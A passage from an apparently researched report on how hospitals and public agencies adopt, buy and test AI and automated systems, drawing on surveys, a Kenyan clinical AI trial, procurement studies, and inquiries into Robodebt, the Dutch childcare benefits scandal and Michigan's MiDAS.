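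The researchers compared these plans with three checks hospitals make on their predictive models: testing for accuracy, testing for bias and monitoring after launch. They counted a check only if it covered most or all of a hospital's models. The table covers hospitals that already used predictive models and is calculated from the researchers' percentages.

| Generative AI in 2024 | Made all three checks | Made one or two | Made none |
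|---|---|---|---|
| Already using it | 47% | 30% | 23% |
| Planning to within a year | 64% | 14% | 22% |
| Later, never or unsure | 30% | 15% | 55% |

Most hospitals that made none of the checks were in no hurry to adopt generative AI, which again suggests advantageous selection. But hospitals that planned to start within a year were more careful than those that had already started. After adjusting for size, finances and other differences, Everson and colleagues found that hospitals making all three checks were 12 percentage points less likely than those making only one to be current users rather than planning to start. They suggest that some capable hospitals were waiting for better evidence.

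This partly contradicts the idea that the second wave of adopters is more dangerous than the first. In this survey, the second-wave hospitals tested more, and the poor testers were concentrated among hospitals that planned to adopt even later or not at all. However, the survey recorded hospitals' plans, and some may not have followed through.

Adoption also varied with hospitals' finances. Among hospitals that were using generative AI or planned to within a year, those in the top fifth for operating margins were 6 percentage points more likely to have started already, and those with the highest share of patients on Medicaid were 9 points less likely.

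Hospitals then adopted generative AI faster than the plans had suggested. Richwine and colleagues found that 77 percent of hospitals used it in 2025. That figure includes tools outside the records system, which the 2024 figure left out, but use within the records system also rose, from 32 to 61 percent. The most common application, which 73 percent of hospitals had, was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. The drafts can contain errors that affect later treatment, but the software doesn't decide what care a patient receives.

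The changes to the survey make hospitals' use of predictive AI harder to track over time. In 2025, 57 percent of hospitals reported predictive AI within their records system, down from 71 percent a year earlier. Hospitals are unlikely to have switched off so many models, so the new questions probably caused much of the fall.

Less wealthy hospitals are catching up in generative AI. In 2025, critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, were 8 percentage points less likely than otherwise similar hospitals to use predictive AI, but there was no clear difference for generative AI. The gap in adoption between hospitals that belong to a system and those that don't was also smaller for generative AI (16 points) than for predictive AI (24 points). Advantageous selection is therefore getting weaker as the technology becomes easier to buy.

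The paper does not cover local testing, so it can't show whether testing increased as fast as adoption. The American Hospital Association's questionnaire (2026) could, because it has separate questions about testing predictive and generative AI. It also covers how many tools come with information on how their developers built and tested them.

Public money may soon speed up adoption in the places that test least. The $50 billion federal Rural Health Transformation Program is set to bring many new AI tools to rural areas, although there is little evidence that they improve access to care or patients' health there, according to *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* (Zionts and Tahir, 2026). If rural hospitals caught up with urban ones in their use of predictive AI, but the share of users that test most of their models stayed at 60 percent, the share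 of rural hospitals using predictive AI without testing most of their models would rise from 22 to 32 percent. Richwine and colleagues point out that the program could also help rural hospitals build the capacity to use AI well, which would change that calculation.

### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Rural hospitals that are short of doctors may also have the most to gain from AI because, as with the error-prone benefit agency, a flawed system can still improve on a worse baseline. Some of the best evidence on this comes from Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers instead of doctors. Clinical officers train for three years and then complete a supervised year.

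Penda developed AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to read a clinical officer's notes during a visit. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The officer has to read a red warning before continuing but can disregard it, so AI Consult is a flagging system.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given about half of its clinical officers access to the tool. A panel of 108 doctors reviewed the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used it. The table shows how much less often the doctors found errors in the visits with AI Consult.

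| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (may be chance) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (may be chance) | 13% |

The baseline error rate was very high. The study's figures imply that the doctors found a significant treatment error in about 57 percent of visits without the tool and 49 percent with it, so the tool prevented one error in every 14 visits. If a clinic with an error rate of 10 percent achieved the same proportional reduction, it would prevent one error in every 79 visits.

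The improvement after the first month came with a great deal of work by Penda. At first, 35 to 40 percent of visits with clinical officers who had the tool ended with red warnings unresolved. The rate was similar among officers without access, for whom the tool ran silently for comparison. Penda then chose respected colleagues at each clinic to promote the tool, coached individual officers and showed them how often they left warnings unresolved compared with their peers. The rate fell to 20 percent among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent among the others. Engineers had also made the tool faster and adjusted its warnings during the first month, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

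The size of the effect is uncertain. The doctors judged written notes, and a tool that prompts officers to write fuller notes can make care look better than it was. Two doctors reviewing the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

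A later trial at the same clinics measured patients' health directly. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the comparison group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool. But the plausible range ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the trial didn't show that patients recovered better.

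It did confirm that the tool improved the officers' notes, and reviewers were more likely to approve of their diagnoses and treatment plans. The researchers found no serious harm caused by the tool. Experts who reviewed 1,000 of its red warnings judged about 4 percent of the advice unsafe or inappropriate, so it is important that the officers could disregard it.

Treatment failures were so rare that even a useful tool's effect would have been hard to detect. A study would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest benefit in clinics like these, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Some benefits may also be rare but important. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri said the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed.

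Penda had a high rate of clinical errors, but it was well equipped to deploy AI. It had used electronic records since 2017, and an earlier system of automatic reminders, along with other quality work, had raised compliance with clinical guidelines from 40 percent to over 90 percent within a year. Its staff checked 100 cases from the first version of AI Consult before building the one in the study, and they could monitor more than 8,000 of its responses a day. Korom and colleagues consider active deployment essential to the results. The Kenyan evidence therefore supports giving AI to clinics that make many mistakes if they can also measure and correct its use. Clinics that can't may see little benefit. Even at Penda, the tool made no clear difference to diagnosis or treatment in the first month, though Penda had already trained its officers and was still improving the software.

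## What buyers know and how public bodies purchase AI

Penda Health built its own AI tool, but most public bodies buy theirs. Someone in the organization takes an interest in AI, a vendor makes a pitch, and the organization compares offers and signs a contract. Each stage could draw in organizations less able to use AI safely, or filter them out.

### Who finds AI appealing

People who know less about AI tend to be more willing to use it, according to Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. They first compared 27 countries, using a survey that asked people whether they agreed, for example, that AI products make their lives easier. Agreement was about 6 percentage points lower in countries with twice the AI skills score, or about 4 points lower after adjusting for life expectancy, education and income.

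They then ran six studies in which individuals took a 17- or 25-question multiple-choice test about AI. The table covers five of them. Its last column is derived from the statistics in the paper.

| Participants | What the study measured | Effect of one more correct answer | Variation that test scores explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use AI for assignments (1–5) | −0.05 | 5% |
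| 401 online participants | Use of AI tools in the past six months (1–5) | −0.09 | 8% |
| 1,006 Americans | Preference for AI over a person in 5 tasks (1–7) | −0.10 | 10% |
| 1,000 online participants | General attitude to AI products (1–7) | −0.04 | 0.5% |
| 1,099 online participants | Preference for AI over a person in 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 | 4% |

In the third study, someone who got ten more answers right scored about one point lower on the seven-point scale. Knowledge explains at most a tenth of the differences between people, and almost none of the differences in their general attitude to AI. The researchers measured knowledge without trying to change it, so a training course might not have the same effect.

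The researchers attribute the pattern to a feeling that AI is magical. People with low scores were more likely to agree that AI "seems like wizardry". But in the third study, this feeling accounted for only 10 to 30 percent of the link between knowledge and preference.

In the fourth study, people with low scores rated AI as less capable than others did and feared it more, yet were keener to use it. Poor judges in the earlier model, by contrast, overrate AI. Warning a low-scoring buyer that a system makes mistakes might therefore change little. A supplementary study found weak evidence that the link between low scores and keenness shrinks when people have to decide on the basis of capability and efficiency, which is roughly how buyers have to decide in a formal purchasing process.

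The type of task matters even more. In the last study, about half of the 1,006 participants considered tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece. The rest considered tasks that people and machines can both do, such as checking a news outlet's sources. Each extra correct answer lowered the preference for AI by 0.12 points in the first group and raised it by 0.08 points in the second. Looking for errors in a food-aid case seems closer to checking sources than to writing an opinion piece, so the people who know most about AI may be the keenest on tools of that kind.

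These participants all answered for themselves, not for an employer. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an organization's choice to buy a system from an individual's choice to consult it. Ten papers it reviews on organizations' choices all discuss data problems, and four mention saving money or time. An official who finds AI magical still has to persuade lawyers, technical staff and whoever controls the budget. The consumer studies therefore give reason to suspect that uninformed agencies are keener on AI, but they are not evidence that such agencies buy more of it.

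Vendors may not have been looking for uninformed customers either. Tully and colleagues asked 36 executives at a large European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, and all 36 chose those who know more about AI. The paper suggests that companies could do better by promoting an "aura of magic" to those who know less, but warns against exploiting them.

### The sales pitch

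Vendors look for customers under pressure. In November 2025, after Congress decided to make states with high error rates pay part of the cost of food aid, SAS published an account of its campaign to sell them error-detection software. One heading reads "The time for states to act is yesterday". John Maynard, who used to lead efforts against improper payments at Ohio's Medicaid program, had spent three months visiting dozens of states for the company. He said some had not realized how much they might owe.

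SAS describes many state food-aid systems as aging, underfunded and "staffed by a shrinking workforce". An agency in that condition is a good sales prospect because it has the problem the product is supposed to solve. It is also less likely to have anyone free to check whether the product works. The announcement gives no figure for how often cases the software flags contain errors.

However, this campaign probably did little to favour weak buyers over strong ones. SAS counted 42 states as heading for penalties, so its pitch applied to nearly every state. Targeting would produce adverse selection only if vendors concentrated on the worst-run agencies or if those agencies were easier to persuade.

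Interviews with city officials suggest that some are easier for vendors to persuade. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) spoke to 19 employees of seven American cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. Sales representatives had considerable influence over what officials believed about AI, mostly through demonstrations. One team bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of wrong information with the vendor. Staff in smaller cities were less likely to know of networks where they could exchange information with other governments.

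But ignorance can also make a buyer cautious. One purchasing specialist told the researchers that she didn't know the risks of AI, and that she wasn't doing her job if she couldn't protect the city from them. She resembles the poor judges in the earlier model who hold back because they know their limits.

### The winner's curse

In a tender, an agency describes what it wants and vendors submit competing bids. The lowest bid often comes from the vendor that has most underestimated the work, a problem known as the *winner's curse*. In this invented example, the vendors' estimates are correct on average.

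| Vendor | Bid | What the system would really cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | $8 million | $12 million |
| B | $10 million | $10 million |
| C | $15 million | $11 million |

An agency that takes the lowest bid chooses A. If the contract lets A charge for the extra work, the agency pays $12 million, 50 percent more than it expected and more than either rival would have cost. An agency that can estimate the cost itself sees that A has left something out and chooses B. With a fixed price, A would bear the loss, but it might test less to save money, or abandon the project.

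The same thing happens with quality. Suppose five vendors charge the same price, and the true quality of their systems has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agency estimates the quality of each system and buys the one that looks best. As in the earlier model, the errors in these estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5 for a good judge and 2 for a poor one.

| | Good judge | Poor judge |
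|---|---|---|
| Average quality the buyer expects | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Average quality the buyer gets | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The poor judge expects twice as much quality as the good judge does but gets half as much. If it invited ten vendors instead of five, the quality it expects would rise to 3.4, but the quality it gets would rise only to 0.7.

A tender can also make poor judges more likely to buy at all. In the earlier model, a poor judge adopted a system worth −1 about 31 percent of the time. If the judge considers five such systems and errs independently on each, the chance that at least one looks worth buying is 84 percent. For a good judge, the chance rises only from 2 to 11 percent. Agencies that shop around without being able to test the systems may therefore buy bad ones sooner, but this result comes from a model and nobody has measured it.

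Many public purchases involve no choice between bidders. Liebman and Mahoney (2013) report in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* that only 51 percent of American federal contract spending from 2004 to 2009 went to contracts with more than one bid. Another 20 percent went to contracts that were open to competition but drew a single bid, and 29 percent went to contracts awarded without competition. A single bidder can't benefit from being more optimistic than its rivals, but the buyer has no other offer to compare with its bid.

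### What vendors tell buyers

Buyers can try to improve their judgment by asking every vendor the same questions. The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 American public bodies, has a form, the AI FactSheet, with 23 questions about how a system works, its training data and how well it performs. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people from vendors and government.

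Vendors explained well what their products were for, but 21 of the 39 forms gave no performance results. Of these, 18 mentioned a performance measure without giving a number. Some other forms gave a number that a buyer could hardly use, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported a test on public data, so agencies could not compare products. 22 forms received the lowest possible score on training data.

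The Coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable register. Some vendors treated the forms as advertisements and worried that competitors would read their answers. Some could not have answered fully anyway, because they had built their product on another company's model and did not know how that company had trained it.

More information would not be enough for every buyer. A privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked vendors for performance figures but didn't know which values were good enough. A form like this helps most when buyers can already interpret the answers, so it could widen the gap between them and weaker buyers.

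### Skilled buyers and hurried buyers

The best evidence that a buyer's skill affects results comes from American federal contracts for services and construction. Simply comparing offices could mislead, because managers may give the hardest contracts to the best staff. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by examining offices where certain kinds of employees had died, since a death can reduce an office's competence for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of its contracts.

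They found that greater competence led to significantly fewer delays, smaller cost overruns and fewer renegotiations. Cooperation within the office seemed to explain much of the effect. A death can also disrupt an office in other ways, such as through grief, so the results might exaggerate the importance of skill. The contracts were not for AI in particular. Skill may matter more when buying AI, because AI bids are probably harder to judge than bids for cleaning or road repairs.

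*Buyer Quality and Procurement Outcomes* (Iossa, Decarolis and colleagues, 2016), an earlier study by the same team, found that the quality of purchasing varied widely between federal agencies and that those differences persisted over time. A researcher could therefore measure an agency's purchasing ability before it buys AI, which a proper test of adverse selection requires.

Good buyers can also buy badly at the end of the fiscal year. Most federal agencies lose any money they haven't committed by September 30, when the year ends. Liebman and Mahoney examined 14.6 million contracts and found that agencies spent 8.7 percent of the year's total in the last week, compared with 1.9 percent if they had spread their spending evenly. A former purchasing officer on the West Coast recalled that at 9 p.m. every September 30, when the fiscal year had just ended in the East, he would get a call asking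 whether he could use some money in the three hours he had left.

Liebman and Mahoney used official ratings of 686 large federal IT projects, worth $130 billion, to see whether haste lowered quality. The ratings combine cost, punctuality and the judgment of each agency's chief information officer. Projects that began in the last week of the year had 2.2 to 5.6 times the odds of a lower rating. If 20 percent of other projects had a poor rating, for example, 35 to 58 percent of year-end projects would have one. The version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2017 also reports substantially lower ratings for year-end projects.

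The Department of Justice is an exception. It can carry unspent IT money over to the next year, and its IT projects showed neither a rush in September nor a fall in quality. It is only one agency with a small number of projects, but the contrast suggests that the deadline causes both problems elsewhere.

Every major agency spent more in the last week of the fiscal year, so these poor purchases do not come only from badly run organizations. Staff who buy well in March may buy badly in September. Pressure to buy quickly can make an organization temporarily less able, which complicates the idea that eager adopters are less able. A capable state that bought AI in a hurry to avoid a penalty could make the same mistakes as a weak one.

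### Extreme cost overruns

Most IT projects cost roughly what their managers expected, but a few go far over budget. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) uses data on 5,392 projects that companies and American federal agencies completed between 2002 and 2014. Among the 4,677 projects whose estimated and actual costs could be compared, the median project cost exactly what its managers had estimated, but the average project cost 1.8 times its estimate.

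The difference comes from 495 projects, about 11 percent of the total, that cost more than double the estimate. Their costs approximately follow a *power law*, in which extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution. Among projects that exceed double the estimate, the share that also exceed *x* times the estimate is about

(*x*/2)<sup>−1.3</sup>

About 41 percent of them therefore exceed four times the estimate, and 5 percent exceed twenty times. The formula slightly understates the risk, because there were more overruns above ten times the estimate than it predicts. The worst case was a job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

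The researchers think the pattern arises because components are connected, so a fault in one part of a system can cause problems in others. A computer simulation of this mechanism produced the same kind of distribution. An AI system that draws on several old databases could be exposed to this risk, while a separate tool on a monthly subscription should be much less exposed.

The real figures may be worse. Only 29 of the 367 companies that Flyvbjerg and colleagues approached shared their data, and the sample leaves out cancelled projects.

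Public projects in the study cost 2.1 times their estimates on average, and private ones 1.4 times. But extreme overruns are not unique to government, since they followed much the same pattern in the federal data as in the companies' data. The study did not measure buyers' skill, so it can't show whether less skilled buyers have extreme overruns more often, but they may be less able to cope with them. A large agency with many projects can absorb one that costs four times its budget, while a small city might have to pay for it by cutting the staff who would have monitored the system.

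### Purchases that skip review

Formal tenders at least give several people a chance to object. One city that Johnson and colleagues studied had ten employees score each bid. But the researchers conclude that cities usually get AI in other ways. Employees can buy cheap software with a government purchasing card, sign up for a free tool, accept a donation or join a contract that another government has already negotiated. The interviews covered seven cities, most of them large, so they don't show how common each route is across the country.

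Many cities use price as a rough guide to risk, so they require less scrutiny of cheap purchases. That works for office furniture, but the harm an AI system can do has little to do with its price. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, gave New Orleans its predictive policing software for free. An IT leader in another city said he could see almost none of the purchases that departments made below a certain amount.

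When every department in a city can buy on its own, one optimistic department may buy a bad tool that the others have turned down, which is an example of the unilateralist's curse. Some cities prevent this by sending every purchase or donation through a central office. Three of the seven cities had also set up a separate review for AI, which could also cover free tools.

A review prevents bad purchases only if the reviewer can stop them. In one city, a vendor refused to provide basic performance information, calling it proprietary. City policy required an AI review before any purchase, so the official in charge turned the product down. In other cities, reviewers had no such power, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

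A city can also acquire AI without deciding to. Vendors add AI features to software it already uses, much as medical records companies do for hospitals, and some refuse to let customers switch them off. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Other cities couldn't remove AI features from software they depended on.

### The right to test

Cities often had to sign a contract before they could use a system, so they couldn't test it on their own cases first. Without such a test, even a skilled buyer is a poor judge of a system. Once a system was in use and its harms were visible, several employees regretted the terms they had agreed to, but cities seldom renegotiated.

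The contract also affects whether a city can check the system afterwards, and even staff capable of monitoring it can lack the access they need. Some vendors refused to say how accurate their systems were for different groups of people or to hand over data they had collected on residents. One city wanted to know whether its gunshot-detection system still worked, but the vendor gave it neither results nor advice on testing, so the staff devised their own measures. Another contract allowed only five phone calls for support.

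The GovAI Coalition offers standard contract terms that require vendors to let governments monitor and audit their systems. Most of the cities planned to adopt only some of the Coalition's terms and questions. A city that buys with a purchasing card usually accepts the vendor's terms, and a city that joins another government's contract often can't add terms to it.

Canada's federal government is less reliant on vendors than these seven American cities, five of which couldn't build AI at all. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the public register of AI systems that the government released in November 2025. Government staff built 43 percent of the 409 systems, and vendors supplied 38 percent. Microsoft supplied 46 systems, about 30 percent of those from vendors.

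The register names the vendor, but readers can't tell from that whether a department has the right to test what it bought. Its entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognize its failures, and many don't mention that the system could be wrong. Departments may do this work without recording it. The register also covers only 42 of more than 200 federal organizations, and it is unclear how many of the rest use no AI and how many haven't reported it.

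Lack of access also matters to outside auditors. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a fairness audit of a public employment agency, recommends that public bodies secure documentation and operational data before they put a high-risk system into use. Otherwise, it argues, they may lack the information to oversee a system that someone else built. This is a general argument about contracts and does not show how many agencies lack these access rights.

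### Do weak buyers buy sooner?

This research shows that weak buyers get worse results, but it does not show that they buy AI sooner. Decarolis and colleagues studied contracts that offices had already awarded, and the studies of IT projects include only organizations that had decided to go ahead, so none of them can show which agencies considered a system and turned it down. Worse results also do not imply adverse selection. In the earlier example of 200 organizations, the less able ones made most of the harmful adoptions even though they were less likely to adopt.

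Agencies with weak purchasing offices might adopt AI later, because their contracts face more delays. That would apply mainly to large systems bought through a full tender. An agency doesn't need a competent purchasing office to get a free or cheap tool, so a weak one wouldn't slow it down.

Researchers could test this by combining two kinds of data for the same government. Canada's register records the date and status of each AI system, while the American studies have measured how well individual agencies buy. A researcher with both could check whether the agencies that were worst at buying ordinary goods and services were also the first to buy AI. The register would have to include agencies that use no AI, to distinguish them from those that had not reported.

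## What inquiries and audits of failed public systems show

Inquiries can make officials hand over emails and testify under oath, so they can establish things that registers and surveys can't. Three of the best-documented failures involved software that looked for benefit overpayments. Four questions help to compare them: whether the agency was under financial pressure, whether it had the skills to test the system, whether anyone warned it, and who bore the harm.

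### Robodebt in Australia

Australian welfare benefits depend on a person's income each fortnight. In 2015, the Department of Human Services began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that compared the income that recipients had reported with what their employers had told the tax office. If the recipient did not explain a discrepancy, or simply confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the period the employer had named, which was often a whole year. It then demanded repayment for every fortnight in which the average was too high for the benefit paid. The overview by the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes this process.

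In a hypothetical case, someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly receives benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging spreads that income over the whole year, as A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each fortnight on benefits, a total debt of A$5,850 that the person does not owe.

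The financial pressure came from the government's wish to cut spending, and ministers expected the package that included the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, often asking employers for exact dates and amounts. The new plan covered 866,857 discrepancies from three years, about 14 times as many as staff would have reviewed in that time. By late 2016, the department was sending 20,000 letters a week. It left its compliance division's phone number off them so that people would have to respond online.

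The department could have found the fault without advanced technical skills by applying averaging to files that staff had already checked by hand and counting how often this produced a false debt. Instead, it launched the online system nationally in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilot. Only about 40 percent of people had made contact during the pilot, so the department could have predicted that the software would average most people's income. By January 2017, the software had averaged the income of 99,404 recipients, 76 percent of those it had processed.

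In late 2014, before Robodebt began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that an assistant director in the department that ran the scheme also worried that nobody had tested the idea with policy, legal or outside experts. The proposal that went to the Cabinet did not mention averaging and said that the law did not need to change.

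After the launch, journalists and welfare groups reported false debts, and members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but neither appealed the rulings nor stopped averaging. In August 2018, a law firm advised in a draft that the method was not permissible, but nobody acted on the advice. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its chief legal adviser reached the same conclusion.

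Investigators disagree about how much of this was ignorance. The Royal Commission's overview calls it "not credible" that anyone closely involved thought the proposal no longer needed a change in the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission heard from more than 40 witnesses and, in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), accepted that some officials honestly saw no difference in principle between Robodebt and the older practice of averaging income as a last resort, after staff had looked for better evidence. It also found that two senior officials had engaged in corrupt conduct, one by misleading the Department of Social Services and the other by misleading the Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government. It cleared four other people, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who was minister for social services in 2015.

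The anti-corruption investigators described the branch that designed Robodebt as profoundly ignorant of social security law. They also blamed a rushed timetable and a manager's unreasonable pressure on staff. They thought competent independent legal advice would very likely have stopped the scheme from going ahead without a change in the law. The legal expertise the branch lacked was easy to obtain, and lawyers in another department had already supplied it.

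Benefit recipients bore the harm. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled a further A$1.75 billion in debts, but by then debt collectors had pressured some people for years. Of the 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), only two deal directly with automated decisions. Many of the others are meant to ensure that legal advice, tribunal rulings and complaints from front-line staff reach people who can act on them.

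### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority has paid parents an allowance for childcare since 2005. For years it wrongly treated many of them as fraudsters, and the scandal brought down the government in January 2021. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, examines in detail an "all or nothing" rule that caused much of the damage. Under this rule, a family could lose its allowance for the whole year because of a missing signature or an unpaid part of its own contribution. A family that had received €8,000 and failed to pay €200 of its contribution could have to repay the full €8,000.

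The law did not require this. In 2009, the government's lawyer advised the tax authority that it could reduce the allowance in proportion to the error, though he thought the strict reading was also arguable. The authority chose the strict reading, and the country's highest administrative court accepted it until October 2019.

Financial pressure made the rule more attractive. The cabinet that took office in 2010 planned large spending cuts at the tax authority. In 2013, after a Bulgarian gang had claimed other benefits using fake addresses, the authority's benefits department received €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it recouped that sum every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits. In the example above, the department could recoup €25 million by taking back the full €8,000 from about 3,100 families, but it would need 125,000 families if it took back only the unpaid €200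 from each. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a second inquiry, concluded that such targets had encouraged officials to look for fraud even where there was none.

The tax authority also used a risk model that learned from past correct and incorrect applications. The model scored new applications on several dozen indicators and selected suspicious ones for staff to check by hand. One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the Dutch data protection authority later ruled discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) says staff couldn't see which information had produced a high score, and criticizes the tax authority for not assessing the risks to human rights beforehand. A reviewer who doesn't know why a case looks suspicious can't easily tell whether the suspicion is reasonable.

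It is unclear how much of the harm came from the risk model. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the childcare provider or agency those parents used. They assumed, without supporting data, that about 80 percent of the parents in such a group were in the wrong. The 2020 inquiry's terms of reference excluded the model, and Amnesty does not attribute all the harm to the model. Officials with the same rule and recovery target could have ruined many families without any software.

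Ministers and the benefits department received several warnings. In 2013 and 2014, civil servants told ministers about the large repayments. In March 2017, a specialist in the department wrote a memo describing its errors and arguing for compensation, but nobody passed it to the responsible minister. That August, the National Ombudsman criticized the treatment of several hundred families, and the department called the affair an isolated case.

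Families on low incomes suffered most, because they received the largest allowances and so faced the largest repayment demands. But the number of victims is uncertain. Officials and other insiders told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 people the government has compensated were not really victims (NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026)). The finance ministry did not explicitly deny this, but said it could not give a number without reassessing every file. Civil servants had warned about the compensation payments too, and ministers and senior officials had again ignored the warnings.

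### MiDAS in Michigan

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud, often without any employee looking at the case. People who later sued alleged that it spread their earnings evenly over several weeks, much as Robodebt did, and that it could treat a failure to answer an online questionnaire as fraud.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency re-examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 percent, according to the trade union newspaper Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The computer had handled all of these re-examined cases alone. In another batch, where staff had played some part, the agency had reversed about 44 percent of the cases it had reviewed by May 2017, according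 to the Associated Press (2017). Staff may have prevented many errors, but the two batches may also have contained different kinds of cases.

By August 2017, the agency had reviewed more than 62,000 cases in which people had not appealed, and had reversed about 44,000, WKAR (2017) reported. The agency had also dropped criminal charges against 186 people. Michigan's penalty for fraud was four times the disputed benefits, the highest in the country, and the state collected it from wages and tax refunds. According to Bridge Michigan, the system flagged 40,000 people with valid claims.

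The state had a financial interest in these penalties. An agency fund made up mostly of fraud fines grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million, and legislators voted to use $10 million of it to balance the state budget, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. This shows that false accusations brought in money, but not that officials tolerated them for that reason. The 2011 figure also dates from two years before MiDAS launched, so some of the growth may predate the system.

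Michigan never properly explained the errors, so it is hard to judge the agency's skills. Records described by Government Technology suggest that data was corrupted during its transfer from a 30-year-old computer system into MiDAS. Officials would neither confirm nor deny this. The records also indicate that officials should have known about the problem more than a year before they stopped letting the system act alone. Appeals could have alerted them too. The state's auditor found that only 8 percent of appeals upheld the fraud finding, and that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, which kept many from appealing in time (Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017)).

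### Lack of skill and refusal to listen

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial pressure | Savings target set by ministers | Spending cuts and €25 million a year to recoup | Fraud fines brought in revenue |
| Skills to test the system | Weak legal knowledge, but an easy test was possible | Staff couldn't see the reasons for a score | Unclear, with signs of a data problem |
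| First known warning | 2014, before launch | 2009, about the all-or-nothing rule | By mid-2014, about a year before it stopped |
| Who bore the harm | Benefit recipients | Parents, especially poorer ones | Unemployed people |

MiDAS comes closest to a failure of skill, because the agency may not have understood what its software was doing with its data. In the other two cases, more technical staff would probably have changed little, because competent people had identified the central problem early on and the agencies carried on anyway. Those agencies are more like the earlier model's deployers that are insulated from the harm they cause than like its poor judges. None of the three agencies was small or poorly equipped by the standards of public bodies. Two were national departments, and the third served a state of about ten million people.

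An agency that ignores warnings lacks, in one sense, the ability to use an automated system safely, because safe use includes correcting errors and switching the system off. But if investigators count every uncorrected failure as proof of inability, failing agencies are less able by definition. Investigators therefore need a measure of ability from before the failure.

The shared financial pressure is also weaker evidence than it looks. Most public agencies face budget cuts at some point, so that pressure can't explain why these three agencies failed and others did not.

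### Sixty-one cancelled systems

A larger set of cases reduces the risk of generalizing from three famous scandals. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identifies 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. The researchers searched news coverage and official documents, asked experts for examples, and recorded every reason that seemed to have contributed to each decision.

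| Reason | Systems |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system worked well enough | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
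| The company withdrew the system | 3 |

The reasons add up to 147, or about 2.4 per system, so outside pressure and an agency's own doubts often went together. An agency that finds that its system doesn't work and stops using it has shown some of the ability that the Australian and Dutch agencies lacked, so the first row doesn't show that half of the agencies were incompetent.

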